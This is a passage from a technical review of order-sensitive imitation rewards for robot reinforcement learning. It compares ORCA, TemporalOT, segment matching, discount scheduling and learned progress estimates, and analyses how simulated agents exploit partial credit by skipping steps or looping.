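| Right arm up | 19.1 | 7.7 | 92.5 | 49.6 |
| Arms out | 3.8 | 1.6 | 72.7 | 8.5 |
| Arms down | 30.4 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 33.4 |
| Average | 14.67 | 6.55 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

(The four scores without pretraining actually average 62.7, which is also close to the figure in the appendix.)

The abstract reports a 6.6-fold improvement here, from 6.55 to 43.3, again over the best frame-level method. But 6.55 is TemporalOT's score, and plain OT scored 14.67. The improvement over OT is about threefold with pretraining and more than fourfold without it. These differences are still large, but they provide little evidence about order, because the success measure checks only the final pose and an agent could reach it by another route. The test is more informative about pace, since an unstable humanoid cannot follow the frames on schedule.

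All of these scores come from the group that developed ORCA. Dong and colleagues describe ORCA but leave it out of their main experiments, which compare several matching rewards. In their conference slides, Huey and colleagues also report that ORCA beats the baselines when given several demonstrations, whether these run at the same speed or at different speeds.

### Pushing the bottle without the stick

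In Stick-push, the agent trained on ordered coverage alone went straight to the water bottle and pushed it without picking up the stick. At the start of the episode, the arm already looks close to the stick, so the agent got partial credit for the frames that show the grasp. It then scored highly on the later frames, in which the bottle moves.

Discounting makes this exploit more attractive. Suppose that fetching the stick delays the agent by k steps, and that skipping it multiplies the reward at the goal by p. If the episode is long and the rewards on the way are small, skipping gives the higher return whenever

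p > γ^k

With γ = 0.9, as in the Meta-World experiments, a delay of 10 steps makes skipping worthwhile for any p above 0.35. With a delay of 20 steps, p only has to exceed 0.12. Huey and colleagues describe the behaviour as a local optimum, where training settles even though a better policy exists. Depending on p and k, it could instead be the best policy under the reward, but they do not report the values needed to tell.

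Their remedy is to train on TemporalOT first. TemporalOT gives every demonstrated frame the same share of the agent's time, so the agent gains nothing by rushing past the stick to reach the bottle. The resulting policy moved slowly and did not pick up the stick either, but it spent time attempting each part of the task. After training switched to ordered coverage, the agent learned to grasp the stick quickly and then push the bottle. It scored 1.25 on the sped-up video, compared with 0.46 without pretraining. On the original video, it scored 0.48 with pretraining and 0 without.

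Pretraining with TemporalOT changes where training starts, but the reward still gives partial credit for a missed grasp. It also brings back the assumption of equal speed for half of training. Where TemporalOT learns almost nothing, pretraining mainly uses up steps that the agent could have spent on ordered coverage. That probably explains the drop from 72.7 to 8.5 on the humanoid's arms-out pose and the lower score on Door-open with the sped-up video. But pretraining helped with two of the four humanoid poses, so TemporalOT's score does not fully predict whether pretraining will help.

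### Distances, unreachable states and long products

An agent that misses a state still gets partial credit, and the amount depends on the distance between images. Suppose a robot has to press a button, and the encoder places the frames with and without the press only 0.02 apart. An agent that never presses the button then keeps exp(−0.02), or 98 percent, of the reward. The loss is larger if the press lasts for several frames, but an agent that skips a short and visually small action still loses little reward. On Push, where the object is small, none of the methods learned the task from the sped-up video.

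For the humanoid, standard image encoders were so noisy that training failed with every matching rule. Huey and colleagues therefore trained a network on 9,038 labelled images to predict joint positions, and measured distances between the predicted positions. When the humanoid fell over, the network still predicted an upright body, so they added a second network that lowers the reward for unfamiliar images. They also added a reward for staying upright. The humanoid results therefore depend on the labelled images and these changes to the reward, as well as on a single video.

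Huey and colleagues expect the policy to fail when a demonstration contains states that the agent physically cannot reach. In the formula, a state that the agent can approach only to within a distance δ multiplies all later rewards by at most exp(−λδ). A constant factor would not change which policy is best. Problems arise when the agent spends its time getting slightly closer to the unreachable state, or when there are many such states and the reward becomes tiny.

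Long demonstrations have the same problem even if every state is reachable. An agent that matches each of 100 frames with a score of 0.9 imitates the video quite well, but the product of its scores, 0.9^100, is about 0.00003. With 40 frames, roughly the length of a sped-up Meta-World video, the product is 0.015. This may be one reason ORCA without pretraining did worse on the longer original videos, though Huey and colleagues do not test it.

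Rescaling the rewards would make the final value larger, but the early rewards would remain far smaller than the later ones. If the agent's first state averages a distance of 0.3 from the 100 frames, its first reward is exp(−30), a few billionths of what the well-imitating agent receives at the end. ORCA gives a reward at every step, but in this case most of the rewards are too small to guide the agent.

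A smaller λ makes the product shrink more slowly. With λ = 0.1, it rises from 0.00003 to 0.35 over 100 frames. But an agent that misses a state by a whole unit then keeps 90 percent of its credit instead of 37 percent, which makes skipping more attractive. Using fewer frames avoids this trade-off if the remaining frames still show every essential step.

### Progress that the agent undoes

Coverage never falls, so ORCA does not withdraw credit if the agent undoes an earlier step. If the robot grasps the stick and then drops it, the grasp still counts. The agent loses reward only because later demonstration frames show the stick in the gripper and its own frames do not, a difference that may be small in the encoder's output. In the running example, an agent that visits 0, 1, 2, 0, 3 earns the full reward at its last step. That is reasonable if the return to 0 is a harmless detour, but not if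 it reverses what the agent did at 1 and 2.

Robotics researchers now treat this as a general problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a single image cannot show how far a task has advanced, because progress depends on which subgoals the robot has completed, in what order, and whether it has since undone any. They recommend keeping a compact memory of completed, pending and invalidated subgoals. ORCA's table holds a graded version of the completed and pending subgoals, but it cannot mark a subgoal as invalidated.

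Partial credit for a failed grasp also appears outside ORCA. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model that divides a task into stages and gives more reward for later ones. A separate network has to detect a stable grasp before the model can advance past the grasping stage. When they removed this check on two Meta-World tasks, the model advanced past grasping too early, and the agent often carried an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way.

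The grasp check addresses the exploit more directly than pretraining does, because it withholds the later reward until the essential step has happened. A similar check could keep ORCA's coverage of the later frames at zero until the robot holds the stick. But someone has to decide which step needs a check and train a detector for it. Yang and colleagues also use 30 demonstrations per simulated task, whereas ORCA works from one video without labels for individual steps.

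## Simpler ways to carry order: segments, discount schedules and progress estimates

TemporalOT, DTW and ordered coverage all solve a matching problem for every episode, but some methods use order more simply. Segment matching compares each agent step with one fixed stretch of the demonstration. Automatic discount scheduling makes the agent learn the early parts of a task first, and TimeRewarder trains a network on many videos to estimate how far a task has advanced. In the one study that tested segment matching, it did almost as well as TemporalOT, but plain OT was not far behind, so it is unclear how much of the success came from order.

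### Segment matching

Dong and colleagues designed segment matching as the simplest reward that still respects time. It divides the T′ frames of the demonstration into T consecutive segments, one for each step of the agent's episode, and makes them as equal as possible. Step t is then compared only with segment Γ_t:

r_t = −min c(t,j), where j runs over the frames in Γ_t

If q is T′/T rounded down and l is the remainder, segment t runs from frame (t−1)q + 1 + min(t−1, l) to frame tq + min(t, l). For example, a 10-frame demonstration and a 4-step episode give segments 1–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10. If the demonstration is shorter than the episode, each segment contains one frame until the frames run out, and every later step is compared with the last frame.

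When both sequences have the same length, step t matches frame t. TemporalOT would do the same with a window of k_m = 0. The rule therefore enforces order by making the agent keep pace with the demonstration. With the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3), the reordered agent loses 2 in total and the looping agent loses 4. But the agent that stalls and then finishes also loses 4, while the agent that skips a state loses only 1.

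### Four rewards on fixed datasets

Dong and colleagues compared segment matching with the nearest-state reward, OT and TemporalOT. Only segment matching and TemporalOT take the order of states into account. OT and TemporalOT solve a transport problem, while the other two just find the closest frame.

Twenty-three of their 32 benchmarks are fixed datasets from D4RL, a public collection. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues took the trajectory with the highest true return as the demonstration and deleted the true rewards from the rest. The table shows total scores on the nine MuJoCo datasets, in which simulated bodies hop, walk or run. An expert scores about 100 on each dataset. Each row is a different offline learning algorithm, and the last column shows the scores from training on the true reward.

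| Learner | Nearest-state | OT | TemporalOT | Segments | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 679 | 662 | 695 | 709 | 709 |
| ReBRAC, default settings | 748 | 729 | 731 | 680 | 796 |
| ReBRAC, tuned | 758 | 752 | 759 | 759 | 796 |
| TD3+BC | 602 | 631 | 647 | 599 | 683 |

With the tuned learner, the four rewards score within 1 percent of each other. They differ more with the other learners, but no reward is consistently best. Segment matching comes first with IQL but last with TD3+BC and untuned ReBRAC. Its last place with untuned ReBRAC is largely due to one dataset, on which it scored 2 before tuning and 44 after.

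The choice of distance had as much effect as the choice of reward. When Dong and colleagues replaced cosine distance with Euclidean distance under IQL, OT rose from 662 to 698 and TemporalOT fell from 695 to 660, which reversed their ranking.

The close agreement after tuning is less informative than it looks, because picking the best of many runs tends to hide differences between rewards. Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two settings for each reward and dataset, then reported the best one. Picking the best one also requires the true task score, which someone who needs an imitation reward usually doesn't have.

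The other datasets provide little evidence that accounting for order helps. Across six maze datasets, the nearest-state reward had the highest total score under IQL, at 404, compared with 383 to 385 for the other three and 390 for the true reward. Scores on most of the robot-hand tasks were near zero with every reward.

Order seemed to matter more when there were several demonstrations. Dong and colleagues increased the number from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, again with IQL. Performance held steady with the two rewards that respect time but fell with the nearest-state and OT rewards. They explain the decline by noting that a state may be close to a frame from the wrong phase of some demonstration.

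The way they combine demonstrations probably contributes. Like Luo and colleagues, they keep the rewards from whichever demonstration gives an episode the highest total. Each added demonstration gives an episode another chance to find a match, which helps poor episodes more than those that already match well, so the scores of good and bad episodes move closer together. A time constraint limits these lucky matches. The additional demonstrations also had lower returns than the first, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the time-constrained rewards used the same demonstrations.

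### Why a fixed dataset can hide the order problem

A reward that ignores order causes trouble when the agent finds a wrong behaviour that scores well. In offline training, the agent cannot explore to find one because it learns from recorded episodes. The learners in this study also discourage actions that are rare in the data. If no recorded robot stands still at the first frame or performs the task backwards, the agent has little opportunity to learn either behaviour, even if the reward allows it.

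The tasks also don't need the reward to encode much order. Running has no subgoals to order, and in a maze, the walls enforce much of the order because the robot must pass through the first corridor to reach the second. The demonstration also comes from the dataset itself, so some recorded transitions match it exactly.

Dong and colleagues also prove a bound on how much better a policy trained on the OT reward can be than one trained on the nearest-state reward. Leaving out a sampling error, the bound is

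(1/(1−γ)) × ( E_data[ρ(R − r_min)] − E_min[ρ(R − r_min)] − α Div )

R is the average OT reward of a state-action pair, r_min is its nearest-state reward, and ρ is the share of its occurrences on which the two rewards differ. The first average is over the behaviour in the dataset, and the second is over the behaviour of the policy trained on the nearest-state reward. Div measures how far that policy departs from the data, and α weights the penalty for doing so.

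According to Dong and colleagues, the bound can be small if the data are mostly poor or mostly close to expert quality, or if the learner is strong. For example, on three datasets of mixed and mostly poor behaviour, the nearest-state reward with IQL scored 200 in total, compared with 161 for OT. The theorem compares two rewards that ignore order and measures performance by the OT reward, which also ignores it, so it doesn't show that order is unnecessary.

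### Order or coverage in online training

The remaining nine benchmarks are the Meta-World tasks of Fu and colleagues, in which the agent must collect its own experience. Dong and colleagues used two demonstrations per task and trained five agents for a million steps with each reward. Each total below is the sum of nine percentage success rates, so the maximum is 900.

| Reward | Total success | Average per task |
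|---|---|---|
| Nearest-state | 0 | 0 |
| OT | 391.9 | 43.5 |
| Segments, raw | 413.4 | 45.9 |
| Segments, smoothed | 439.5 | 48.8 |
| TemporalOT | 449.6 | 50.0 |

The smoothed version averages each reward with its neighbours in time. If the width of the smoothing curve is measured in steps, the smoothing is very light, because each step keeps about 79 percent of its own reward. The improvement in the total comes entirely from Door-lock and Basketball, where the raw version varied most between agents.

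Dong and colleagues conclude that agents make little or no progress online without temporal constraints. The nearest-state reward scored zero, which fits this conclusion, but OT also has no temporal constraint and reached 87 percent of TemporalOT's total. The largest difference in the table is between these two rewards, nearest-state and OT, which both ignore order.

OT adds coverage to the nearest-state reward, so an agent can no longer get an almost perfect score by staying near the first frame. Dong and colleagues mention undeserved credit for initial states but attribute it to a lack of temporal structure, although missing coverage explains the failure at least as well.

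The comparison between OT and raw segment matching is a better test of order. Segment matching beat OT on all nine tasks, which is some evidence that time constraints help. But its lead averaged only 2.4 points and was about 1 point or less on five tasks. Each success rate comes from five agents, with four evaluations of ten episodes each, so differences this small could easily be noise.

Dong and colleagues did not include a reward that enforces order without coverage, such as DTW with a free end, so their results can't properly separate the effects of the two. If such a reward failed as completely as the nearest-state reward, coverage would be more important than order.

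### Why TemporalOT's lead shrank

TemporalOT beat plain OT by an average of 26 percentage points per task in Fu and colleagues' experiments, but by only 6 in Dong and colleagues'. Both studies used a discount factor of 0.9, two demonstrations, a million steps and five seeds. The table below shows the lead on each task, with three tasks added together.

| Task | Lead in Fu and colleagues | Lead in Dong and colleagues |
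|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| Door-lock | 30.6 | 23.3 |
| Window-open | 32.8 | 5.5 |
| Hand-insert | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Button-press | 7.2 | −1.1 |
| Push | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Door-open, Lever-pull and Stick-push together | 115.0 | 3.7 |
| Total | 230.4 | 57.7 |

The lead on Basketball and Door-lock largely persisted, and these two tasks account for three quarters of the total in the later study. Most of the lead on the other tasks disappeared.

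Demonstration quality is one possible reason. Fu and colleagues released their demonstrations for only two tasks, Basketball and Door-open, so Dong and colleagues recorded new ones for the other seven and noticed that some were suboptimal. Poor demonstrations could lower success rates under both rewards and so shrink the difference between them. TemporalOT's success rate fell from 55 to 21 percent on Window-open and from 37 to 9 percent on Hand-insert, which fits this explanation.

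That explanation does not fit Door-open, where the lead fell from 48 points to less than 4 even though the demonstrations were the same. However, Dong and colleagues gave the policy camera images instead of the numerical states that Fu and colleagues used in their main experiment. Fu and colleagues found that agents sometimes learned faster with images. But they compared TemporalOT only with automatic discount scheduling when using images, so their results do not show whether images also help plain OT.

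Luck may also have played a part. On Door-open and Stick-push, Fu and colleagues' OT agents had standard deviations of 35 and 42 points, which suggests that some agents learned the task and others didn't. With five agents, one or two more successes would change the average a lot.

The OT reward itself may also differ. In their list of settings, Dong and colleagues mark the window width as specific to TemporalOT, but not the context length of three frames. If their plain OT reward also used the context cost, it already had one of TemporalOT's two sources of order information. The released code would show whether it did.

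The earlier study used 100 test episodes per evaluation and the later one used 10, which affects the noise but should not favour either reward. Of the remaining explanations, the policy input and the context cost seem to me the most likely to matter on Door-open, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

In a third comparison, on videos at their original speed, Huey and colleagues found a slightly higher average return for OT than for TemporalOT. A time window seems to help a lot on some tasks, but the average lead of 26 points is probably not a good estimate of what it adds elsewhere.

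### Raising the discount factor as the agent progresses

Automatic discount scheduling (ADS) leaves the OT reward unchanged and controls how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for tasks in which the agent must learn the earlier parts before it can do the later ones properly.

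Their main example is Basketball. When they used only the first part of the demonstration, the agent quickly learned to grasp the ball. With the whole demonstration, it instead swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved the empty gripper to the basket. Most of its later frames looked like the demonstration because the arm was in the right place.

The agent sometimes lifted the ball during training, but it usually dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Early in the episode, these attempts earned more reward than sweeping the ball away, but later they earned much less. Suppose lifting earns 1 more at the start but 3 less around step 60. With γ = 0.99, the later loss is discounted to about 1.64, so sweeping looks better. With γ = 0.9, it is discounted to less than 0.01, so lifting looks better. The agent can then practise lifting until it is good enough to carry the ball.

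OT gives every frame its own share of the reward, so a low discount factor makes the early frames count most. Under ordered coverage, most of the reward comes at the goal, so a low discount factor instead makes skipping the stick more attractive.

A low discount factor makes the agent neglect the end of the task, so ADS raises the factor gradually. To measure progress, ADS finds the nearest demonstrated frame for each agent frame and lists the frame numbers. It then finds the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest strictly increasing list that can be made by deleting numbers from the original. In the running example, the faithful agent's frame numbers are 1, 2, 3, 4, so the length is 4. The reordered agent's are 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives a length of 3, and the looping agent's are 1, 2, 1, 2, which gives a length of 2.

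The variable k records how many steps the agent can already follow. ADS compares the first k + 1 steps of the latest episode with the same part of each demonstration, and compares the demonstrations with each other in the same way. If the agent's best result is at least 90 percent of the worst result between two demonstrations, k increases by one. The discount factor is then

γ = α^(1/k), with α = 0.2

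so that a reward after step k has a weight of at most 0.2. This gives γ = 0.85 for k = 10, 0.97 for k = 50 and 0.98 for k = 100.

Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine Meta-World tasks, with ten demonstrations per task and eight seeds. It had the best final success rate on seven tasks, although they claim an improvement on all nine in the abstract. It also did better than four fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99 and two schedules that raised the discount factor at a preset rate. On Basketball, the discount factor stopped rising as intended while the agent learned to grasp and lift the ball.

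Fu and colleagues' results were less favourable to ADS. With only two demonstrations, it did hardly better on average than plain OT with γ fixed at 0.9. A fixed low discount factor may therefore provide much of the benefit on short tasks. The progress measure's standard is also based on less data when there is only one pair of demonstrations.

ADS encourages the agent to learn the parts of a task in order, but it doesn't make the reward depend on order. An agent that visits every demonstrated state in reverse still has an OT cost of zero at every step. Its longest increasing subsequence has length 1, so the discount factor would stay low, but no discount factor can produce a penalty when the cost at every step is zero.

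Liu and colleagues also tried using the order measure as the reward, giving a frame 1 if it was part of the longest increasing subsequence and 0 otherwise. This reward performed poorly. They suggest this is because it ignores small differences, so an agent whose frames all have the right nearest neighbours gets a perfect score even if the gripper is slightly off the handle. This suggests that a useful reward needs to measure closeness as well as order.

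An alternative to ADS is to start with a shortened demonstration and lengthen it as the agent progresses. This improved on plain OT but not on ADS. If the progress estimate is too low, a shortened demonstration gives no reward for later steps, while a low discount factor only makes those rewards smaller.

### Learning progress from many videos

With enough videos, a network can learn what progress looks like, and no matching is necessary during training. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to look at two frames from the same video and predict how far apart they are in time. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the correct answer is

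d(u,v) = (v − u)/(T − 1)

The progress estimate for a pair is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. Training uses pairs in both directions, and uses close pairs more often than distant ones so that the network learns to recognise small steps. The network predicts one of 20 ranges between −1 and 1 (or a mixture of neighbouring ranges) instead of a single number, which makes training more stable.

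The agent's reward at each step is the network's prediction for its current frame and the next one, plus a bonus if the task is solved. The network therefore stores the order of states. If the agent closes a door that the videos show opening, the prediction should be negative.

When Liu, Wen and colleagues trained the network without the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on Stick-push and Basketball because the network scored failed grasps as partial progress. Similar partial credit led the ordered coverage agent to ignore the stick.

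They tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks with 100 videos per task. After 200,000 steps, the agents succeeded almost every time on nine tasks. These agents also did better on nine tasks than agents trained on Meta-World's own detailed reward, which programmers wrote by hand with access to the simulator. On three tasks, combining 20 videos of people with a single robot video worked much better than using either alone.

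These results are not directly comparable with those of TemporalOT or ordered coverage, which learned from one or two videos without a success signal. TimeRewarder's success bonus is also large, with a weight ten times the highest progress reward in the first 100 episodes. Without the bonus, no agent solved any task within 200,000 steps, though the agents completed parts of the tasks. That is a short training run, so the progress reward might be enough on its own with more training.

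The same experiments show a limit of time windows. When Liu, Wen and colleagues varied the starting positions of the robot and objects much more than usual, TemporalOT did no better than plain OT or ADS, even with the success bonus. They argue that matching works best when the agent and the demonstrator start in nearly the same position. Restricting which frames may match does not help if the frames look different from the beginning. Ordered coverage did better than ADS overall, but its results varied a lot between tasks.

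### Whether looping can fool a progress estimate

Liu, Wen and colleagues state that stalls, loops and backward movements receive low or negative rewards. A perfect predictor shows how far this holds. For the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3), each step forward is worth 1/3:

| Agent | States visited | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2/3, −1/3, 2/3 | 1 |
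| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1 |
| Stalling, then finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Never finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 |

Looping adds no reward beyond the first step, since each move back cancels a move forward. But the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so reordering or skipping steps doesn't reduce it. With discounting, an agent that skips steps even gets a slightly higher return than one that completes them all in order, because it reaches the end sooner. The progress reward thus distinguishes forward from backward moves at each step, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent has completed the earlier steps.

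A real network may penalise a jump that no video contains. In one window-opening example, the arm copied the opening motion without touching the handle, and the estimated progress rose only when an arm made contact. The success bonus also gives the agent much less incentive to skip an essential step once it has solved the task a few times.

However, the rewards around a loop may not cancel with a real network, because it predicts each pair separately. It may give 0.010 for a small movement forward and −0.008 for the same movement back, so each two-step loop earns 0.002. Over a 125-step episode, that adds up to about 0.12. This is much less than the 1 for completing the task but more than the agent would get for standing still, so an agent that hasn't discovered how to finish could learn to keep looping.

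If the network instead assigns a position to each single frame and the reward is the change in position, the rewards around any loop back to the same frame add up to exactly zero before discounting. Liu, Wen and colleagues tested this version, and it did worse than predicting from pairs of frames. They did not measure how much reward either version gives to loops. Their examples of failed behaviour are the mid-air window opening and the robot grasping a ball but never lifting it.

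Tasks that return to a similar-looking state cause a more basic problem. Liu, Wen and colleagues describe a robot that reaches towards a drawer, puts an object inside, and pulls its arm back. The arm looks the same on the way in, with four steps left, as it does on the way out, with one left, so the network can only predict the average of 2.5 steps.

In the example with the side rooms, the demonstration is A, B, A, C, A. A network that averages over the visits to A places it in the middle of the task, B a quarter of the way through, and C three quarters of the way through. The demonstrated path then earns a total of zero, while an agent that goes straight to C and stays there earns 1/4. The agent therefore earns more by skipping B, although the expert visits B before C in every video.

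Liu, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the network a history of recent frames in such cases, but they do not test this. The history would have to be longer than the longest pause, as it would for a policy that sees stacked frames.

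## What order-sensitive rewards cost

Order-sensitive rewards usually take more computation than the simplest rewards, but the difference hardly matters when a neural network already has to encode every image. Their other drawbacks are larger. Many of these rewards depend on steps other than the current one, which makes them harder to learn from. They rely on assumptions about speed, endpoints and distances, and they can penalize an agent that does a task correctly in a different order.

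### Computing time

Suppose an episode has T steps, the demonstration has about as many frames, and each state is a list of d numbers. Computing the distance between two states takes on the order of d operations. Dong and colleagues give the time complexities of the first four rewards in the table, and the others follow from the number of entries each algorithm fills in.

| Reward | Operations for one episode, up to a constant | Distances for T = 125 |
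|---|---|---|
| Nearest-state | dT², or (d + log T)T with a search tree | 15,625 without the tree |
| Segment matching | dT | 125 |
| OT | dT², plus T² per Sinkhorn round | 15,625 |
| TemporalOT | (d + k_c)T², plus T² per Sinkhorn round | 15,625 |
| DTW | dT² | 15,625 |
| DTW with a band of width w | dTw | 2,515 for w = 10 |
| Soft-DTW | dT², with a second pass through the table | 15,625 |
| ORCA | dT² | 15,625 |

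Dong and colleagues put the total computation for OT at dT² because they expect Sinkhorn's iteration to add no more than the distances do. That is reasonable for encoded images, where d can be in the thousands. If a simulator describes the state in a few dozen numbers, several hundred rounds of Sinkhorn take more computation than the distances. The search tree for the nearest-state reward, by contrast, helps only when d is small.

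The time window in TemporalOT apparently doesn't reduce computation, although it could. According to Dong and colleagues, the published code assigns a very large distance to every pair outside the window and then solves the whole problem. This keeps the weight inside the window, so the code avoids the flaw in the printed constraints. A program that left out the pairs outside the window would handle only 2,515 of the 15,625 pairs.

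With camera images, calculating the reward adds little to the computation needed to encode the images. ResNet50 needs roughly 4 billion multiplications to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, or 500 billion for 125 frames. The full cost matrix takes 32 million, and a thousand Sinkhorn rounds take about another 32 million. DTW and ORCA need far fewer operations after the cost matrix, but each entry in their tables depends on neighbouring entries, so they are slower on a graphics processor than you would expect from the operation count.

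Fu and colleagues report that a TemporalOT run took an average of one hour on a single workstation when the policy received numerical states, and three hours when it received images. A run has a million steps, so a one-hour run has at most 3.6 milliseconds per step for simulation, image encoding, matching and learning. A real robot would take longer than that just to move.

Matching takes up a large share of the computing time with fixed datasets and many demonstrations, because no time is spent on simulation or encoding. On one maze dataset, Dong and colleagues needed 20 minutes to train an agent for a million steps. Labelling the dataset against 20 demonstrations took 48 minutes with OT and 58 with TemporalOT. They conclude that training is no longer the bottleneck. This is true for a single run, but the labels can be reused, and the five training runs they use in their experiments with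 several demonstrations would take 100 minutes.

### Rewards that depend on later steps

A program can compute the nearest-state reward as soon as it receives the state. Segment matching also needs the step number and the length of the episode, which Meta-World fixes in advance. ORCA and DTW with a free end use only the steps so far. OT, TemporalOT, soft-DTW and DTW with fixed ends need the complete episode, because a later step can change what an earlier one matches.

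Using several demonstrations can remove this difference. If the program keeps only the rewards from the best-matching demonstration, it can't identify that demonstration until the episode ends, so even the nearest-state reward isn't available until then.

Waiting for an episode to end is a small inconvenience for learners that store past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Fu and colleagues' program runs an episode, labels it, adds it to the buffer and then updates the agent. The delay matters more in a long task, because the agent can't learn from an attempt until it is over and the program can't use the reward to stop a hopeless attempt early.

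A more serious problem, which Fu and colleagues raised about OT, is that identical steps can earn different rewards. In their example, two five-step episodes start with the same two actions and then diverge, and OT rewards those two actions differently in each episode.

To see the effect on training, suppose the demonstration is (0, 1, 2, 3) and two agents both move from 0 to 1.4:

- One continues to 2 and 3. Its visit to 1.4 matches the demonstrated 1, at a distance of 0.4, and earns −0.1.
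- The other continues to 1 and 3. Its later visit to 1 takes the exact match, so 1.4 has to match the demonstrated 2, at a distance of 0.6, and earns −0.15.

After each step, value-based learners move Q(s,a), the critic's prediction for action a in state s, towards

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the buffer contains both episodes equally often, the critic learns a reward of −0.125 for the step to 1.4, which is wrong in both cases. As the policy changes, so does the mix of episodes, and the critic has to relearn the value of a step that hasn't changed.

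A change late in an episode can affect how earlier steps are matched. Fu and colleagues do not test how much this harms training separately from the loss of order. TemporalOT reduces the problem by letting each step match only nearby frames, but the fixed weights link neighbouring windows, so late changes can still affect earlier matches.

Memory can't fully solve this problem because an agent can't observe its future. One way to avoid it is to give the agent only the total score at the end of the episode, as Chen and colleagues do when they fine-tune robot models with DTW. Individual steps then have no conflicting labels, but the agent gets much less information about which steps were good.

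### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

ORCA avoids this problem, but its reward depends on the past, which can also make a critic inaccurate. Two agents imitating (0, 1, 2, 3) can both be at 2 after three steps, one having visited 0, 1, 2 and the other 0, 0, 2. Moving to 3 earns a reward of 1 for the first agent, but only 0.37 for the second, which skipped 1. A critic that receives only the position and the step number predicts the same value for both, about 0.68 if both cases occur equally often.

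The critic therefore underestimates the benefit of visiting 1. It values the choice at step 2 as the immediate reward plus its own estimate of what follows. The rewards at steps 2 and 3 are higher for visiting 1, and the critic can learn this because the agents are in different places at step 2. But it cannot distinguish the agents from step 3 onwards, so the 0.63 that the skipping agent loses at step 4, and again at every later step it spends at the goal, does not count against the decision to skip. Some learners add up several real rewards before relying on the critic, but this helps only over that number of steps.

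The problem also arises outside imitation learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the robot's state contains only current requests and deliveries, a learner that treats the reward as a function of that state will behave suboptimally.

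The agent therefore needs extra information wherever earlier steps leave no trace in its state.

### A clock, a memory or a progress variable

The simplest remedy is to add a clock to the agent's input, as Huey and colleagues do. They report that the agent can then estimate future reward reasonably well in practice. This is plausible because agents that follow the same policy tend to make similar progress by the same time. For segment matching with a known episode length, the agent needs only a clock as extra information. For ORCA, the clock is only an approximation, since both agents in the example above reach 2 at the same time. Huey and colleagues call the clock an empirical trick and leave better learning algorithms for such rewards to future work.

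A more general solution is to give the policy and the critic a memory. Stacked frames cover only short gaps. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, so it has no fixed limit on the length of the gap, but it has to learn what to remember, often from very few successful episodes.

ORCA offers a more direct option, because its table contains the missing history. Each new row of coverage values depends only on the previous row and the current distances. If the agent received the latest row along with its state, the reward would no longer depend on anything hidden. For a 40-frame demonstration, this would add 40 numbers to the input. Huey and colleagues don't test this, though it would be a simple experiment.

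For a few distinct subgoals, a single progress variable is enough. Reward machines formalize this idea. As *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) defines it, a reward machine has:

- a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state
- a labelling function that turns the environment's state into a symbol, such as "in room B"
- a transition function that picks the next machine state from the current one and the symbol
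- a reward for each machine state.

In the example with the side rooms, the machine needs three states: neither room inspected, B inspected, and B then C inspected. It moves from the first to the second when the agent enters B, and to the third when the agent then enters C. Entering C before B leaves the state unchanged. If the agent receives the machine state along with the current room, standard reinforcement learning works again.

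The threshold heuristic of Huey and colleagues is close to a reward machine whose state is the number of completed subgoals. The labelling function is the difficult part, because detectors that identify events from images will make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) addresses a related limitation by extending ordinary reward machines, which can only output fixed numbers, to represent noisy rewards.

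A program can try to learn the machine when the rule behind the reward is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes agents that record their episodes and pass them to an algorithm that finds a small machine consistent with the rewards. If the reward is computed from a demonstration, the program already contains the rule, so storing the relevant part of the calculation is simpler.

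### Assumptions and settings

Segment matching and TemporalOT assume similar speeds, and the right window width for TemporalOT is hard to know in advance.

Fu and colleagues also tried a window that moves with the agent. For agent frame i, the window is centred on whichever of the first i demonstrated frames looks most similar. This did slightly better than the fixed window. It should help an agent that falls behind, but not one that gets far ahead, because the centre can never be later than demonstrated frame i. It can also conflict with the fixed weights, because if the agent stays in one place, its windows may all cover the same few frames and leave the other demonstrated frames with no permitted match.

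Another option is to relax the weights with partial optimal transport, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for incomplete demonstrations and outliers. The plan then moves only a chosen share of the weight and leaves the rest unmatched. Suppose the demonstrator pauses at the start and visits 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. If the plan has to move only two thirds of the weight, an agent that visits 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 has a transport cost of zero, as it should. But an agent that visits 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and never reaches 3 also has a transport cost of zero, because the plan can leave the goal unmatched just as it can the pause.

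DTW needs no window, but its endpoints are fixed, so the video has to start and end at the right moments. Trimming the video is therefore part of specifying the task. If the video shows the demonstrator's arm moving back after closing a drawer, the agent has to copy that too. ORCA has a similar requirement because its reward at every step depends on how close the agent is to the last frame.

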